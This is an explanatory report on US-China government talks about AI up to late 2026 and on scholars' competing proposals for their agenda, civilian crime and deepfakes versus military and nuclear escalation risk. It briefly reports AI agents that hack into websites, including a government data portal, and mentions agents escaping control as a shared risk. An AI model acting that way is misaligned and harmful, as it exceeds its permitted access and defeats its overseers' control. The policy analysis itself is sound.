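# What a US-China AI dialogue could cover, and how far the two governments agree on military AI

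## How the official talks on AI began and what they have agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping committed in November 2023 to US-China talks on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI), and officials first met in Geneva in May 2024. They held no further sessions in the next two years, but Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks. In September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue, with a further round in November, and an incident channel for warning each other directly of serious AI incidents. They have agreed to talk but have agreed less on what to discuss, and most public information about the agenda comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

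### Some terms

Chinese policy writing often divides security into two parts. Traditional security covers threats from other states' armed forces, including nuclear weapons, arms races and war. An AI system that picks targets for a navy falls under this heading. Non-traditional security covers threats from anywhere else, such as crime, terrorism, fraud (including fraud that uses AI to clone voices) and social disruption. Some threats are hard to classify. For example, the victim of a cyberattack may not know for weeks whether a state or a gang was behind it. The division still matters for the agenda because different ministries handle the two parts, and people in both countries disagree about which the talks should take up first.

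Government representatives hold official dialogue, or Track 1, while scholars, former officials and companies hold unofficial dialogue, or Track 2. Because participants in Track 2 talks do not commit a state to anything, they can discuss issues in more detail but cannot settle them by themselves. Experts in these talks have clarified terminology, worked through case studies and simulated conflicts involving AI, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

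After an official meeting, the governments sometimes issue a joint text, but more often each publishes a readout, its own summary of what happened. A joint text is stronger evidence of agreement, because negotiators from both sides have gone over every word and either government can later hold the other to it. A government writes its readout partly for a home audience, and may leave out what went badly or present as common ground a remark that the other side merely did not dispute. If two separate readouts match on a point, they are nearly as good as a joint text. If only one government reports the point, it is that government's claim. A point that appears in no document and that an official mentions in an interview afterwards is weaker evidence still. Almost all the evidence on the US-China AI talks consists of readouts and interviews.

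### From San Francisco to Geneva

After months of preparation by officials, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, during the yearly summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a multilateral text on AI, earlier that month at the first AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, but they had not previously had a channel for AI talks between the two governments alone.

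The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes their membership most fully. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the US delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, supported by the science ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. The agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance did not lead. Geopolitechs infers from this that Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

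The two readouts fit that inference fairly well. The US side called the discussion "candid and constructive" and described open communication on AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition". It also raised the misuse of AI, including by China, without giving details; Geopolitechs supposes that the US side meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese side called the talks "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and presented them as follow-up to what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco. It objected to US restrictions on China's AI sector and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in making rules for AI. The US side did not endorse a UN-centred approach and spoke instead of building a "global consensus".

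So each government raised a complaint that the other was unlikely to act on. They agreed that AI brings large opportunities and serious risks and that it needs some form of global governance. That was a modest result for a first session, though neither side had promised more. They issued no joint statement and announced no project. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese delegates also proposed joint research and development, which US officials were likely to resist for the same security reasons behind the export controls.

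Both governments said they wanted to continue the talks. In Washington on 6 June 2024, Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy, suggested that in a second round they could exchange information on how they align frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) with human values. That would have been a technical agenda about civilian systems, and no official session took it up in the next two years.

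### The interval, and the Beijing summit of May 2026

The only result of those years came at the APEC summit in Lima in November 2024, where Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the Geneva session with producing that statement. The session may have helped, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it. The article also reports that the two governments had held no formal discussion of AI risks since Geneva.

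Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to Geopolitechs, many observers expected his administration to restart the talks, but it showed little enthusiasm, and the two governments' dealings over AI centred on chips and computing power instead. By early 2026 some Chinese scholars and former officials were calling for broader engagement on AI. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the official (Track 1) dialogue at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February, though neither spoke for the government.

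Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Bessent was the first to comment on the AI discussions, in a CNBC interview during the summit. He said the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors (people or groups that act for no government). He pointed to sudden jumps in the capabilities of American models, citing Anthropic's Mythos as an example. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) also reports that Bessent thought Beijing was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. No Chinese official is on record as agreeing with that explanation.

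Trump was vaguer when Fox News asked whether he and Xi had agreed on guardrails. He said that they had talked about it and that guardrails were hard to propose between competitors, but that "we want to have some guardrails." China made the formal announcement on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. The White House had made no formal announcement when Geopolitechs published its account.

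For some months, China had confirmed only that there would be a dialogue, and the public account of its purpose came from Bessent. Guo gave no details of its scope. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said that the countries should "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off". AI Safety China took this as a hint that Beijing would discuss more than the spread of models to non-state actors. Bessent also predicted that talks could start within four to eight weeks, which China did not confirm. They started about four months after the summit.

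### September 2026: one agreement, two accounts

The new talks began inside a trade negotiation. On Sunday 20 September, a Chinese delegation led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng met an American one led by Bessent in New York. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, also attended. A short report on the day's talks by Xinhua, China's state news agency, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end, after the economic and trade issues.

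Four days later, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within the trade talks, because the two governments had already held their first session on AI in Geneva. Later reports have been inconsistent as a result. Xinhua called November's meeting the "next round", whereas Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) described it as the first.

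Security officials and diplomats ran the 2024 session in Geneva, but the officials in charge of tariffs and investment ran the 2026 talks in New York. The trade officials meet often, which should help to prevent another two-year gap. But the AI talks may now continue only if the trade relationship holds, and the trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

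Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House released a fact sheet on the outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) quoted its passages on AI in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua published the Chinese account on 26 September in a dispatch of a few sentences, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and Guo Jiakun added to it at a press briefing on 28 September.

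| Point | White House | Xinhua and the Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A "dialogue on artificial intelligence" (Xinhua); the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Guo) |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
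| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Xinhua reported no such agreement, and Guo went on saying "artificial intelligence" |
| Wider setting | A fact sheet on the results of the state visit | Guo asked for a central UN role in global AI governance |

The two governments' accounts match almost word for word on substance. Each told its own public that they would hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, meet again around November and set up a channel for incidents. This is good evidence that they did agree, even without a joint text, but they agreed only on procedure. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

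The White House said Xi had accepted "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported this as a decision by both leaders. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed it to the White House, which is safer because the claim came from one side and Chinese officials were still using their own term days later.

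The dispute over the name has little bearing on what the talks can cover. The administration uses "superintelligence" to mean "AI", so the two titles refer to the same subject, although in technical writing the word usually means a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. Because the governments described even the name of their dialogue differently within a day, a claim that they agree on something harder needs a source from each side.

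CBS News also reported that the two governments agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, which it listed separately from the AI incident channel. Anadolu Agency's report of Guo's briefing did not mention military matters. The possible topics Anadolu attributed to Bessent were AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

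### November 2026: a speech, a summit and a date

Bessent gave his fullest description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit. The Treasury released the prepared text that day. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the speech covered AI alongside the new boards that the two governments had created for trade and investment.

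Bessent wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He again mentioned the incident channel, which either government could use to quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

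This agenda was wider than the one Bessent had described in May, when the purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By November he had added testing models before release and human judgment, and the talk of misunderstanding suggested that the two states were themselves a source of danger. But Bessent called these expectations, and they were the American side's. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

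Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of that year's APEC summit. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records one agreement about the relationship as a whole, which was to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This was Xi's proposal, and the Chinese side did not say that Trump had accepted it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global rules that could hold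 the technology back at the APEC leaders' meeting the same day. The two positions are compatible, since a government can refuse global regulation and still coordinate with one rival, but it is unclear how much coordination Trump wants.

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, so for now the evidence for it comes from an interview.

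The governments had promised a round of AI talks for November, separate from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly, "China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"), a report on a Taiwanese news site, says the two sides confirmed a session for 27 November, eight days after the presidents met, and prepared for it through the trade consultations. The report dates from before the 27th, so it is evidence that the governments planned the session, but not that they held it.

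UDN names He Lifeng and Bessent as the heads of the September talks but does not name the leads for November. The two teams had by then held several rounds of contacts, in person and online, about the agenda, topics and participants. Bessent is the likely American lead because of his public role, and the continued use of the trade mechanism suggests that He Lifeng would lead the Chinese side, but neither is confirmed.

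Whether defence officials take part is not public either. Xinhua's report on the New York talks named only He, Bessent and Greer, and UDN mentions no defence ministry or armed forces in connection with either round. Neither outlet published a full list of delegates, so military officers or civilian defence officials could have attended. China-US Focus had suggested in 2024 that later rounds might include defence departments. As of late November 2026, the only officials publicly known to have discussed AI in the revived talks were responsible for trade and finance.

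## The case for starting with non-traditional security

Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made an early case for putting crime and other civilian problems ahead of military ones. They claim the US and China have more room to agree on non-traditional security than on traditional security. Their article came out in the Chinese magazine *World Affairs* on 1 January 2024, four months before officials first met in Geneva. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, translated it as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*.

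### How Wang and Zhu reach their order

Wang and Zhu start from public alarm about AI. In March 2023, more than a thousand executives and researchers called for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, another 350 compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear weapons. Wang and Zhu write that AI has not yet shown destructive power on the scale of nuclear weapons, and that talk of extinction has a touch of science fiction and romanticism. But they think the leading AI powers have to respond to public concern. They also think the new institutions created over a year, including a UN advisory body with Chinese and American members, had made talks easier.

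They then set two tests for a topic: how urgently the governments need to discuss it, and whether the governments' existing positions could lead to agreement. They order the topics by the second test and never rank them by urgency.

They see only a few possible points of agreement on military AI. The governments could choose to be more open about their positions, and they could discuss how to prevent and manage crises and avoid an arms race. (The English translation has "military intelligence issues" here, but the Chinese phrase refers to AI in the armed forces, not spying.) They doubt that the main AI powers can agree on arms control in the short term.

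Their evidence for that doubt is a change to the US Political Declaration, a set of voluntary commitments on military AI. Washington first published it in February 2023 and announced in November that 46 countries supported a revised version. The revision dropped a passage on keeping humans in charge of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Wang and Zhu say the United States cut the passage because strategic forces are sensitive, the technology is widespread, and inspection is hard. They add that a norm binding both nuclear and non-nuclear states would be even harder to achieve. They cite no American source for this explanation, so it is their own interpretation of Washington's motives.

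On non-traditional security, Wang and Zhu find that Chinese and American principles use different words for similar ideas. Both countries want humans to control machines, oppose AI products that discriminate by nationality, religion or belief, and say that AI should improve human well-being. Wang and Zhu ask whether the governments could turn these shared ideas into a common text, and offer China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 as a framework. They discuss the agreement on basic principles under non-traditional security and do not claim that the two countries share military principles, although CSIS's introduction to the translation places the agreement in the defence sphere.

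They also argue that AI is worsening the same domestic problems in both countries, including terrorism, unequal access to technology, and problems with privacy and fairness. On this basis, they propose four areas of practical cooperation. Their list ends with "and so on", so they did not mean it to be complete. The table adds what the governments would have to do under each proposal.

| Proposal | Wang and Zhu's heading | What the governments would have to do |
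|---|---|---|
| Openness about positions on military AI | Traditional | Exchange doctrine and policy documents, without limiting any weapon |
| Communication on crises and arms races | Traditional | Name contacts with the authority to answer, probably including defence officials |
| A common text on principles | Non-traditional | Negotiate wording that each side could later hold against the other, and agree what the technical terms mean |
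| Exchange of domestic practice | Non-traditional | Send regulators to explain their rules and how well they work |
| Methods and standards for identifying AI-generated video and text | Non-traditional | Share detection methods and, to go further, get companies to use labels that work in both countries |
| Joint action against crime and terrorism | Non-traditional | Agree which acts count, share evidence and act on each other's requests |
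| Restraint in export controls | Non-traditional | Limit a tool that Washington uses to protect its lead and its security |

The proposals become much more demanding towards the bottom of the table. Regulators could explain their rules to each other in an afternoon, but joint police work needs legal procedures and some trust in how the other side will use shared names and phone numbers. Restraint in export controls would require Washington to change a central part of its China policy.

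Starting with non-traditional security makes sense, for reasons that Wang and Zhu only partly spell out. The two governments can compare ways of detecting fake videos without revealing much about their armed forces, whereas a navy that explains where its targeting software fails tells a rival how to defeat it. Both governments face fraud and fake videos at home whatever the other does, often from third parties, so they can gain from cooperating without trusting each other's intentions. An early result on a minor subject could also give officials a reason to keep meeting when relations get worse.

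### Where the argument is weak

Military topics look harder than civilian ones partly because Wang and Zhu compare them unevenly. They ask whether the governments could agree on military arms control, which would need inspection, but for civilian topics they mostly ask whether the governments could talk. A voluntary exchange of military policy documents would be about as demanding as an exchange of domestic AI rules, and the documents already exist. Zhu had listed them two years earlier in a Tsinghua report, *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021; roughly, "The challenges of militarised AI and how China and the US could respond together"), including China's position paper on military AI and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The easiest military topics may therefore be no harder than the easiest civilian ones.

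The three reasons also apply better to arms control than to the passage that Washington deleted. Inspection matters when one government promises to limit something and the other needs to check. The passage stated a principle in a voluntary declaration, so it would not have involved inspections. The spread of AI is not an obstacle specific to military agreements either, since cheap and widely available AI also makes AI-assisted crime hard to police.

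Less than a year after the article appeared, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The Star's *Why US should adopt 'Chinese approach' in AI* (2025) calls this the first step of its kind. The two presidents set up no way to check compliance, so the statement does not contradict Wang and Zhu's forecast about arms control. But they did endorse the principle that Wang and Zhu had used to show how hard military agreement would be.

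Similar principles are weaker evidence of room for agreement than Wang and Zhu suggest. A month after their article, Sun Chenghao and Liu Yuan, also of Tsinghua, found much the same overlap in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (2024), but qualified it. They explain that China calls for a "people-centered approach", while the United States asks for human involvement in decisions as part of "responsible AI". Suppose a welfare office uses software to refuse claims. Having an official sign each refusal might satisfy the American wording, but the Chinese wording raises the broader question of whether the system serves the public. Sun and Liu also doubt that the countries can soon reconcile their approaches to privacy, intellectual property and technical standards, and Wang and Zhu's civilian list depends on some of these.

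Zhu had reason to expect disagreement over a common text. In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (roughly, "Trends in the global governance of AI security", 2023), Zhu and Su Shi wrote that the United States and Europe use "soft rules", meaning non-binding principles and good practices, to build their own advantage. American officials could easily suspect China of doing the same with a text based on a Chinese government initiative. Wang and Zhu partly allow for this by suggesting that negotiators also work from documents that both countries have already issued.

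Export controls fit badly under non-traditional security, the easier heading. They are among the sharpest disputes between the two countries, and Washington justifies them on national security grounds. Wang and Zhu count them as non-traditional because of their effect on the AI industry's supply chains, but classifying them by their purpose would put at least some of them under traditional security. Official talks also tend to stall on technology restrictions and sanctions, as Sun and Zhang (2024) observe in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* In September 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the AI discussions, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. The case for starting with civilian topics is stronger without export controls, although Beijing may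 not agree to leave them out.

Wang and Zhu want joint action to stop irresponsible uses of technology from disrupting "political stability and public safety", but they do not define crime or terrorism. "Political stability" could cover a video that criticises the government as well as one that recruits bombers, and American officials could hardly help to suppress the former. However, SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (May 2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. For the two to cooperate on this, negotiators would probably have to name particular acts, such as cloning a relative's voice to obtain money, and leave out political stability.

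The authors' doubts about extinction probably shaped their list too. The list has nothing specific on losing control of advanced systems, testing models before release or using AI to make biological weapons. By May 2026, Chinese experts were giving these subjects much more attention. AI Safety China reported that month's warning from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, that a loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published before the Shenzhen meeting, included AI agents that escape control among the shared risks. This followed OpenAI's acknowledgement that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

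The agenda that Bessent described in November 2026 matches the 2024 list only loosely. Testing models before release could count as an exchange of domestic practice. The closest item to the incident channel is crisis communication, which Wang and Zhu had classed as a military topic. The agenda fits their broad category of non-traditional security better than it fits the topics they listed, because that category still covers threats such as a runaway AI agent or a criminal with a powerful model.

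### Later proposals for the same order

Zhu's writing shows that the order was based on feasibility rather than importance. The 2021 report urged restraint in developing and using AI weapons and called for more discussion of military AI in official talks, though it conceded that politics might prevent a dedicated official channel. In April 2024, weeks before the Geneva session, Zhu and Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), advised the governments to begin with topics other than military AI. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu (2024) write that agreement on social governance "may be more feasible" than agreement in the "sensitive domain of military security". They proposed leaving military AI mainly to unofficial talks for the time being, because the governments had little trust in each other and a US election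 was approaching.

Xiao and Zhu had evidence besides the deletion from the US declaration. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had run unofficial talks on AI and international security since 2019, usually twice a year and in third countries when the participants met in person. The scholars generally thought that AI-enabled weapons were the most important subject. They worked through scenarios, such as the use of autonomous weapons and the deployment of autonomous technologies in space and the deep ocean, and a working group agreed on the meaning of 25 terms. They still disagreed about how to tell autonomy from intelligence, a distinction that any limit on autonomous weapons might need. These specialists made slow progress on military AI even though they met regularly, so officials in a new forum could expect to do worse. But the talks also showed that discussing military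 AI can produce some agreement, and Xiao and Zhu wanted such discussions to continue.

Several other scholars have recommended a similar order, but most of them work at CISS, so their views are not independent. The centre also does commissioned research for Chinese ministries, including the Foreign Ministry. This gives its scholars a way to reach officials, but it does not make their proposals government policy.

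Sun has written the most on the subject, with various co-authors, and has mainly tried to make the civilian agenda easier to start. With Liu, he suggested beginning with terminology and each country's policies, then moving to uses of AI against drugs, crime and terrorism. Two weeks after Geneva, Sun and Zhang (2024), in *Keeping the genie bottled*, proposed small pilot projects in areas where they thought the governments already agreed, such as climate, narcotics, cross-border crime and remote medical care. They also suggested adding AI to the governments' existing dialogues on these subjects. Officials who handle drug cases, for example, already have contacts and procedures they could use. But work on AI would then stop whenever one government suspended the drug talks.

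By November 2024, Sun and Zhang wanted to divide the agenda differently, into technological safety and application security. Technological safety covers faults in AI systems, such as biased algorithms and weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Application security covers how people and states use AI and the effects of that use, including misuse by non-state actors, military use and unemployment. They wanted the technical discussions to start with reliability, controllability and explainability (whether people can work out why a system produced a given result).

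This division cuts across the one that Wang and Zhu use. An image-recognition model can make the same mistake in a hospital and on a warship, and engineers can discuss the mistake without settling what either country may do with its warships, which is useful for a first meeting. The security problem remains, because a method that makes a civilian model more reliable may do the same for a weapon. Application security also includes both retraining for workers and military AI, so the governments would need another way to choose between them. To keep sanctions from dominating the meetings, Sun and Zhang suggest settling the aims beforehand, through unofficial talks or a preliminary government meeting, and having delegates work through specific cases.

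Ao Gu, then an intern at the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes starting further from security. In *U.S. and China should have a open-minded AI discussion*, Gu (2024) argues that the two countries should first help developing countries use AI, especially in education and medical research. Gu cites a World Economic Forum estimate that generative AI could automate or assist with about 20 percent of teachers' clerical work, which would help most where teachers are scarce. In Gu's view, neither country has all the money and expertise for such projects, but the United States leads in private investment and China in young AI talent.

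A project of this kind could get officials used to working together. Even if it succeeds, it might not make security disputes easier to settle, since Gu picks the subjects partly because they avoid those disputes. Medical research may eventually run into them, because it often depends on patient data, and Gu acknowledges that both governments worry about privacy and biometric information crossing borders.

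Later proposals from CISS are more specific. In June 2026, it published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). In his essay, Sun still sees considerable room for cooperation outside the military field and warns against "rushing into substantive military dialogues". But his list of civilian topics now includes loss of control, biosecurity and terrorists' use of AI alongside deepfakes and unemployment. He has also become more ambitious about military principles since Lima, and wants the two governments to persuade other nuclear powers to accept human control over nuclear weapons.

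Dong Ting, also of CISS, develops Wang and Zhu's proposal on AI-generated content in another essay in the collection. Dong wants the two countries to have compatible technical standards for labelling content, so that people on either side can trace where a video came from and whether someone altered it. Because a convincing video can take minutes to make and days or weeks to verify, Dong also wants the governments to consult for a few hours through their existing crisis channels before responding politically. However, Dong observes that disinformation has barely featured in US-China talks on AI and usually comes up as an accusation, so even a modest technical topic has not been easy to get onto the agenda.

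Support for limited civilian cooperation extends beyond Tsinghua. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai recommended exchanges on deepfake detection and the origin of content, and a focus on high-risk problems such as AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks, according to AI Safety China. Unlike Wang and Zhu, she attached a condition that China would not passively submit to risk assessments or compliance rules defined by the United States alone. That could complicate even an exchange on testing methods if American officials arrived with a finished standard. Cai also proposed red lines for AI in nuclear command, so she does not leave military questions for later.

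Xiao has shifted her focus towards the risks of the most capable models. In September 2026, CISS posted a Chinese version of her article for *Foreign Policy*, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026; roughly, "China and the US should advance AI safety together"). She writes that the two countries are starting to converge on at least the importance of AI safety, and points to leaders of AI companies in both countries who have spoken publicly about preparing for much more capable systems. Her proposals in the June collection included confidence-building measures on military AI, so she does not want the talks to be purely civilian either.

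Some Chinese scholars would give military AI higher priority from the start. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, of two Shanghai universities, argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025) (roughly, "How AI in US armaments affects China-US strategic stability") that American use of AI in weapons could encourage a nuclear first strike and set off an arms race. They want China to strengthen its own AI forces and seek more cooperation with the United States on AI in armaments. Qi Haotian of Peking University, in the same collection as Sun and Dong, proposes making military AI a core subject of security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons, because he thinks fast, AI-assisted forces could turn an isolated incident into a confrontation before commanders regain control. If he is right, the urgency test that Wang and Zhu set aside would favour a different order of topics.

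## The case for starting with military and nuclear risk

Most people who want the talks to start with military AI agree that it is the hardest subject, but they would put it first because a mistake there could start a war between two nuclear powers. Two papers from the Brookings Institution made this case in the months before the Geneva session. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* places military uses of AI ahead of data sharing and labels for AI-generated content, even though it describes the effect of military AI on strategic stability as "arguably the most difficult" challenge on the list.

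The roadmap's military proposals were modest. Both armed forces already use AI to fly aircraft, recognise targets and analyse intelligence, so a general ban was unachievable. The governments could instead agree on how thoroughly to test such systems before fielding them. They could also aim for an early success by agreeing that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Export controls and China's domestic surveillance would stay out of the talks, because neither government would compromise on them.

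The second paper, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024), called for officials to discuss human oversight of AI-enabled systems and their compliance with international law, to avoid unintended escalation. Xiao and Zhu drew on the same dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua and advised beginning elsewhere in an article published the same month, but the Brookings team thought the dialogue had shown that the two sides could narrow their differences.

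### How a machine's mistake could start a war

Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can start when a system malfunctions, or when a government uses one in a way it may not realise is provocative. The system then acts, the action does harm, and the injured state responds. That state sees what the system did but not why, so it may be unable to tell a malfunction from an order.

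Suppose two navies are shadowing each other with uncrewed boats. The crisis could unfold like this:

1. Bad weather distorts a sensor signal, and one navy's software classifies a turning boat as the start of an attack.
2. The commander knows that the other navy's weapons also react at machine speed, and thinks there is no time to check with a second sensor or a phone call.
3. The software has usually been right and cannot explain its reading, so the commander trusts it and fires.
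4. The other navy sees a shot and assumes that someone meant it. Its own software recommends a reply, and its commander has even less time.
5. Each reply brings more AI systems into use, and any of them may fail too.

Qi argues in the June collection by Xiao and colleagues that the speed of such a battlefield could "seduce" commanders into escalating. In the same collection, Xiao warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as systems become more autonomous and opaque.

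AI can also add to nuclear danger when it works correctly. Qi points out that it could help the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces. If the weaker side doubted that its weapons would survive a first strike, it might feel pressure to use them before losing them. A rule that only humans may order a launch would not remove that pressure. The rule also would not help if the human acted on a false warning or chose from options that software had skewed towards escalation. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) raises both of these risks.

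The evidence for all this is thin because no such war has happened. Some large language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises, but simulations are weak evidence of how officers would treat the advice. War on the Rocks reports that a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026, during the US operation against Iran. If that account is right, it is the closest real case to the mechanism, but one case is not enough to tell how common the problem is.

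Sisson accepts that there is no agreed way to estimate the probability of such a crisis. AI could also prevent some errors by giving commanders better information sooner. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, noticed this advantage when playing through conflict scenarios. The case for putting military AI first therefore depends mostly on how bad a mistake could be.

### What the Brookings-Tsinghua exchanges produced

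The unofficial dialogue began after Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister at a forum in July 2019, Xiao recalled in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of an online event. The teams held their first round that October and had held 14 by June 2026. Two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the project.

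Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, has led the American team in recent years. Other American participants include Sisson, Ryan Hass of Brookings, and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs war games. Xiao, Sun, Dong and Lu have taken part on the Chinese side. Some participants want official talks to begin with civilian topics, although they have spent years discussing military ones themselves.

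Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, said the teams published nothing for the first few years so people could speak freely. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on its understanding of AI, and he thought the most useful ones covered how AI systems fail. A country that believes the other is ignoring these failures has a reason to do less safety work itself in order to keep up. The memos gave each team evidence that the other knew about the failures, but could not show whether either country's armed forces were addressing them.

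Schneider wrote crisis scenarios in which players could not tell which country had caused an accident, and later put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The two sides took turns choosing scenarios, so each could see what the other feared most. Lu said almost everyone kept returning to the need for a human in the loop.

By April 2024, the teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that such weapons need appropriate human oversight or control, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings.

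Their best-known product is a pair of parallel glossaries, usually described as one shared glossary. Xiao and Zhu wrote of agreement on the meaning of 25 terms, but the published texts give each team's own definitions so that readers can see where they differ. The Chinese team published the first part of its glossary as CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The American text, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), appeared that August, and the team added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. None of the American definitions is official.

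Some of the later glossary terms deal directly with the feared escalation. The American team defines "unintentional escalation" as military activity that crosses a line important to one participant when the acting state did not mean to cross it or did not expect to. An "out of control" crisis includes one in which governments have little confidence in their ability to tell which of their own actions will escalate it. An officer who knows how the other side uses a word is less likely to misread a warning, although a glossary cannot prevent unintentional escalation or an out-of-control crisis.

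The dialogue's influence on the governments is harder to judge. Kahl noted with pride that Biden and Xi had endorsed human control over nuclear launches, a principle the teams had already agreed on. But Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations for Biden, says in Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails* that an understanding on AI and nuclear command was one of two American priorities when official talks began, so the officials may have reached the principle without the scholars. Even this early success took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*.

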